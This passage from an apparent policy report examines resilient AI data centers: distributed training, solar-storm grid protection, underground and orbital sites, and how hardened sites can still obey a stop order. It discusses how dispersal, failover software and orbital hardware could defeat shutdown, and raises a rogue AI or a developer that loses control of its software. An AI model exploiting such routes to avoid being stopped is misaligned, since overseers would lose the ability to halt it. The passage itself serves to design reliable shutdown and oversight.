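The technical difficulty is the amount of data that the sites have to exchange. Take a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, and suppose that each correction takes up 2 bytes. A full set of corrections is 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. A link that carries 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second needs

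1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 10<sup>12</sup> = 16 seconds

to send it. On Meta's large training system, a step takes about 20 seconds, so exchanging corrections after every step could nearly double the training time unless the chips computed and communicated at once.

In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site takes many training steps alone before the sites combine their results. If they combine results every 100 steps, the exchange adds 16 seconds to 2,000 seconds of training, or less than 1 percent. But the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

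If one of four equal sites burns down, a run designed this way can continue at three-quarters of its speed. A distant second site protects well against a fire, a tornado or a local grid fault, but much less well against a severe solar storm if both sites are on the same grid. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are about 1,000 kilometers apart, but both are on the Eastern Interconnection. The Atlanta site's GPUs have no backup power, and researchers expect Wisconsin to be among the places a solar storm would damage most.

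Separate sites also share software, so a bad update can reach both Georgia and Wisconsin within minutes, even though a flood in Georgia can't reach Wisconsin. Donnellan and colleagues warn that spreading work over several locations makes synchronization harder and can add unnoticed faults. In their survey, 53 percent of 74 respondents with major IT system outages named software or firmware faults as a common cause, and 51 percent named errors in configuration or change management. Google's staff made a mistake of this kind in London in 2022, when they steered traffic away from three zones instead of one. Updating one site first and waiting a day would catch many such faults, though this is harder when all the sites are working on one training run and need compatible software.

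Dispersal can make a run easier or harder to interrupt, depending on the design. If all the sites work in lockstep, stopping any one of them stalls the rest, so a run over five sites gives officials five places to stop it. A run that can survive the loss of a site removes this advantage. Officials would have to stop every site, perhaps through five courts or five governments. If each order had a 95 percent chance of prompt obedience, the chance that all five worked would be

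0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77.

Dispersal is a problem mainly when the developer refuses to stop the training or has lost control of the software that runs it, because otherwise one command to that software can stop the job everywhere. Even then, stopping four of the five sites would slow the training to a fifth of its speed, which could gain useful time.

### Protecting the grid from solar storms

Hydro-Québec reportedly spent about C$1.2 billion after the 1989 blackout on capacitors that block storm currents in its long power lines. The capacitors also let the lines carry more power, so not all of the money was for storm protection. Capacitors in the lines can set up electrical oscillations that damage generator shafts. A cheaper option is to put a capacitor in a transformer's ground connection, but the blocked current can then flow through neighboring transformers, so utilities have to plan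 these devices for a whole region.

American grid owners must at least study the problem. NERC's standard TPL-007 has them test their systems against a once-in-a-century storm with a geoelectric field of

*E* = 8 × *α* × *β* volts per kilometer,

where *α* adjusts for latitude and *β* for the local rock. Both are 1 in Québec. In Northern Virginia *α* is about 0.25, so with average rock the test field is about 2 volts per kilometer. A second test, for small areas of intense disturbance, starts from 12 instead of 8 and gives about 3. If a test shows that the voltage would collapse, the planners have to fix the problem. If it shows only that a transformer would overheat, the standard asks the owner for suggested remedies.

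Two volts per kilometer looks low compared with the US Geological Survey's estimate of more than 10 volts per kilometer in parts of Virginia in May 2024. The transformer in the earlier worked example would be well below the threshold for a heating study at 2 volts per kilometer, but would exceed twice that threshold at 10. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the estimate is for the worst spots rather than the average along a line. Virginia's grid also survived that storm. But a utility could pass both tests and still be badly prepared for a storm like the one in 1859.

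Spare transformers shorten a blackout but don't prevent it. In a 2012 trial, crews moved three large spares from St. Louis to Houston and had them working within a week, whereas a new one can take years to arrive. A spare costs several million dollars, and many substations need a particular design, so a stockpile has to include designs that fit.

Grid protection does little against heat, floods or attack, and nothing about voltage sags from ordinary line faults, which ride-through rules address. However, it is the only one of these measures that leaves every existing means of stopping a data center in place. The utility can still disconnect the data center at its breaker, and the phone networks and control rooms that officials would need in an emergency are more likely to have power. Grid protection also benefits hospitals and homes, so it would be worth paying for even if no AI data center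 used the grid.

### Underground and in orbit

After the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began considering underground data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that missiles later hit the Bahrain site too, and that OpenAI still has not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt Emirati complex, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The Emirati government has not published a design or a price for the underground centers, but a small project in northern Italy gives some idea of the cost. The University of Trento and several companies are building a data center called Intacture about 100 meters down in a working dolomite mine, for about €50 million.

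Rock protects chips and storage well against drones, fire and storms, but it doesn't remove their heat. To carry a gigawatt of heat away in water that warms by 10 degrees, a site needs

10<sup>9</sup> / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kilograms of water a second,

where 4,186 joules warm one kilogram by one degree. That is 24 cubic meters a second, the flow of a small river. The intake pipes, the power lines and the fiber would all have to come to the surface, where an attacker could find them. An underground site would still be a harder target, which is why advocates of deterrence by sabotage object to such sites. The country's own officials would lose little control, since they could enter through the door or shut off the cooling water.

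Computers in orbit are not exposed to floods or earthquakes and do not depend on the grid. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The launch cost depends mostly on weight. If computing satellites supplied 100 watts per kilogram, which is optimistic, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10 million kilograms. Excluding the cost of the satellites themselves, launching that weight at $1,500 a kilogram would cost $15 billion, three times the price of a gas plant with the same capacity. At $200 a kilogram, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, the launches would cost $2 billion.

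Solar storms would affect these satellites directly. They heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and drags on low satellites, and fast particles from the Sun corrupt memory and damage chips. In February 2022 SpaceX lost 38 of 49 newly launched satellites in a fairly weak storm. Those satellites were unusually low at the time, and satellites in their final orbits mostly survive much stronger storms. But a severe storm could affect a whole fleet within hours, and repair crews could not get to the damaged satellites.

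A satellite is also hard to stop from outside. It has no breaker or fuel line to cut, and its solar panels keep powering the chips if the ground loses contact. American rules partly address this by requiring every licensed satellite to have a reliable way to stop its radio transmissions, such as a timer or a command from the ground. Regulators wrote the rule to prevent interference, but it could also help contain a rogue AI, which can do very little from orbit if it cannot transmit. The rule would be much stronger if it required a timer that silenced the satellite unless the ground kept renewing its permission to transmit.

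### Hardened sites that obey a stop order

Supporters of continuity can reply that none of this protection has to make AI uncontrollable. A hospital can have backup power and still have a fire alarm that empties the building. They are right in principle, but the design would have to meet several requirements that proposals for an off switch have mostly left unresolved.

The stop has to act between the chips and every power source, so a site would need a breaker between its last batteries and the racks, or a way to cut the racks' network links. The AI system must not be able to reach the controls for either.

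The stop channel must also last as long as the computing. Suppose a site has 48 hours of diesel, but its supervisors' network fails after 5. The chips could then run for 43 hours while nobody could stop them remotely. A fail-stop design would halt the site when the network failed, but that would defeat the purpose of the diesel. The better solution is to protect the supervisors as well as the chips, with a satellite link, a second control room in another region and trained staff on site. These measures would cost very little compared with a $5 billion power plant.

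Failover software can also conflict with a stop order, though less obviously. If officials shut down a site, the software restarts the work elsewhere, just as it would if the site had burned down. Better failover software would undo the order faster. To prevent this, a signed order would have to reach the software before the restart and forbid it at every site, including those in other countries. Developers would also need to keep the order in force after a blackout, so that machines did not resume the forbidden job when power returned.

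Finally, somebody has to test the switch. If a stop mechanism breaks without anyone noticing once every *M* years on average, and staff test it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about

*T* / (2*M*).

With *M* = 10, a yearly test leaves a 5 percent chance of failure, and a monthly test leaves 0.4 percent. Two independent mechanisms tested yearly would both be broken about 0.3 percent of the time. Monthly tests cost little when the site is used for training. If it runs a service worth $11 million an hour, the owner would want to test one part of the site at a time while the rest serves users.

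A cooperative owner on the ground faces no technical obstacle to doing any of this. An owner who has lost control of the software would have to rely on the breaker and the on-site staff, because reliable controls inside the chips don't exist yet. Owners have little commercial reason to pay for a switch that outsiders can use, so a government would probably have to require one.

Critical infrastructure laws could help ensure that AI sites can be shut down, because they give regulators a list of the large sites and a license to which they can attach conditions. Singapore has yet to write its detailed rules, and could require a tested way to stop a site as well as a plan to keep it running. But critical status could also make officials reluctant to shut a site down. Texas already exempts certain critical industrial customers from its disconnection rule, and AI companies with critical status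 would have a good argument for the same treatment. To avoid that, a law would have to protect the services people depend on, such as a hospital's records, without protecting every training job in the same building.
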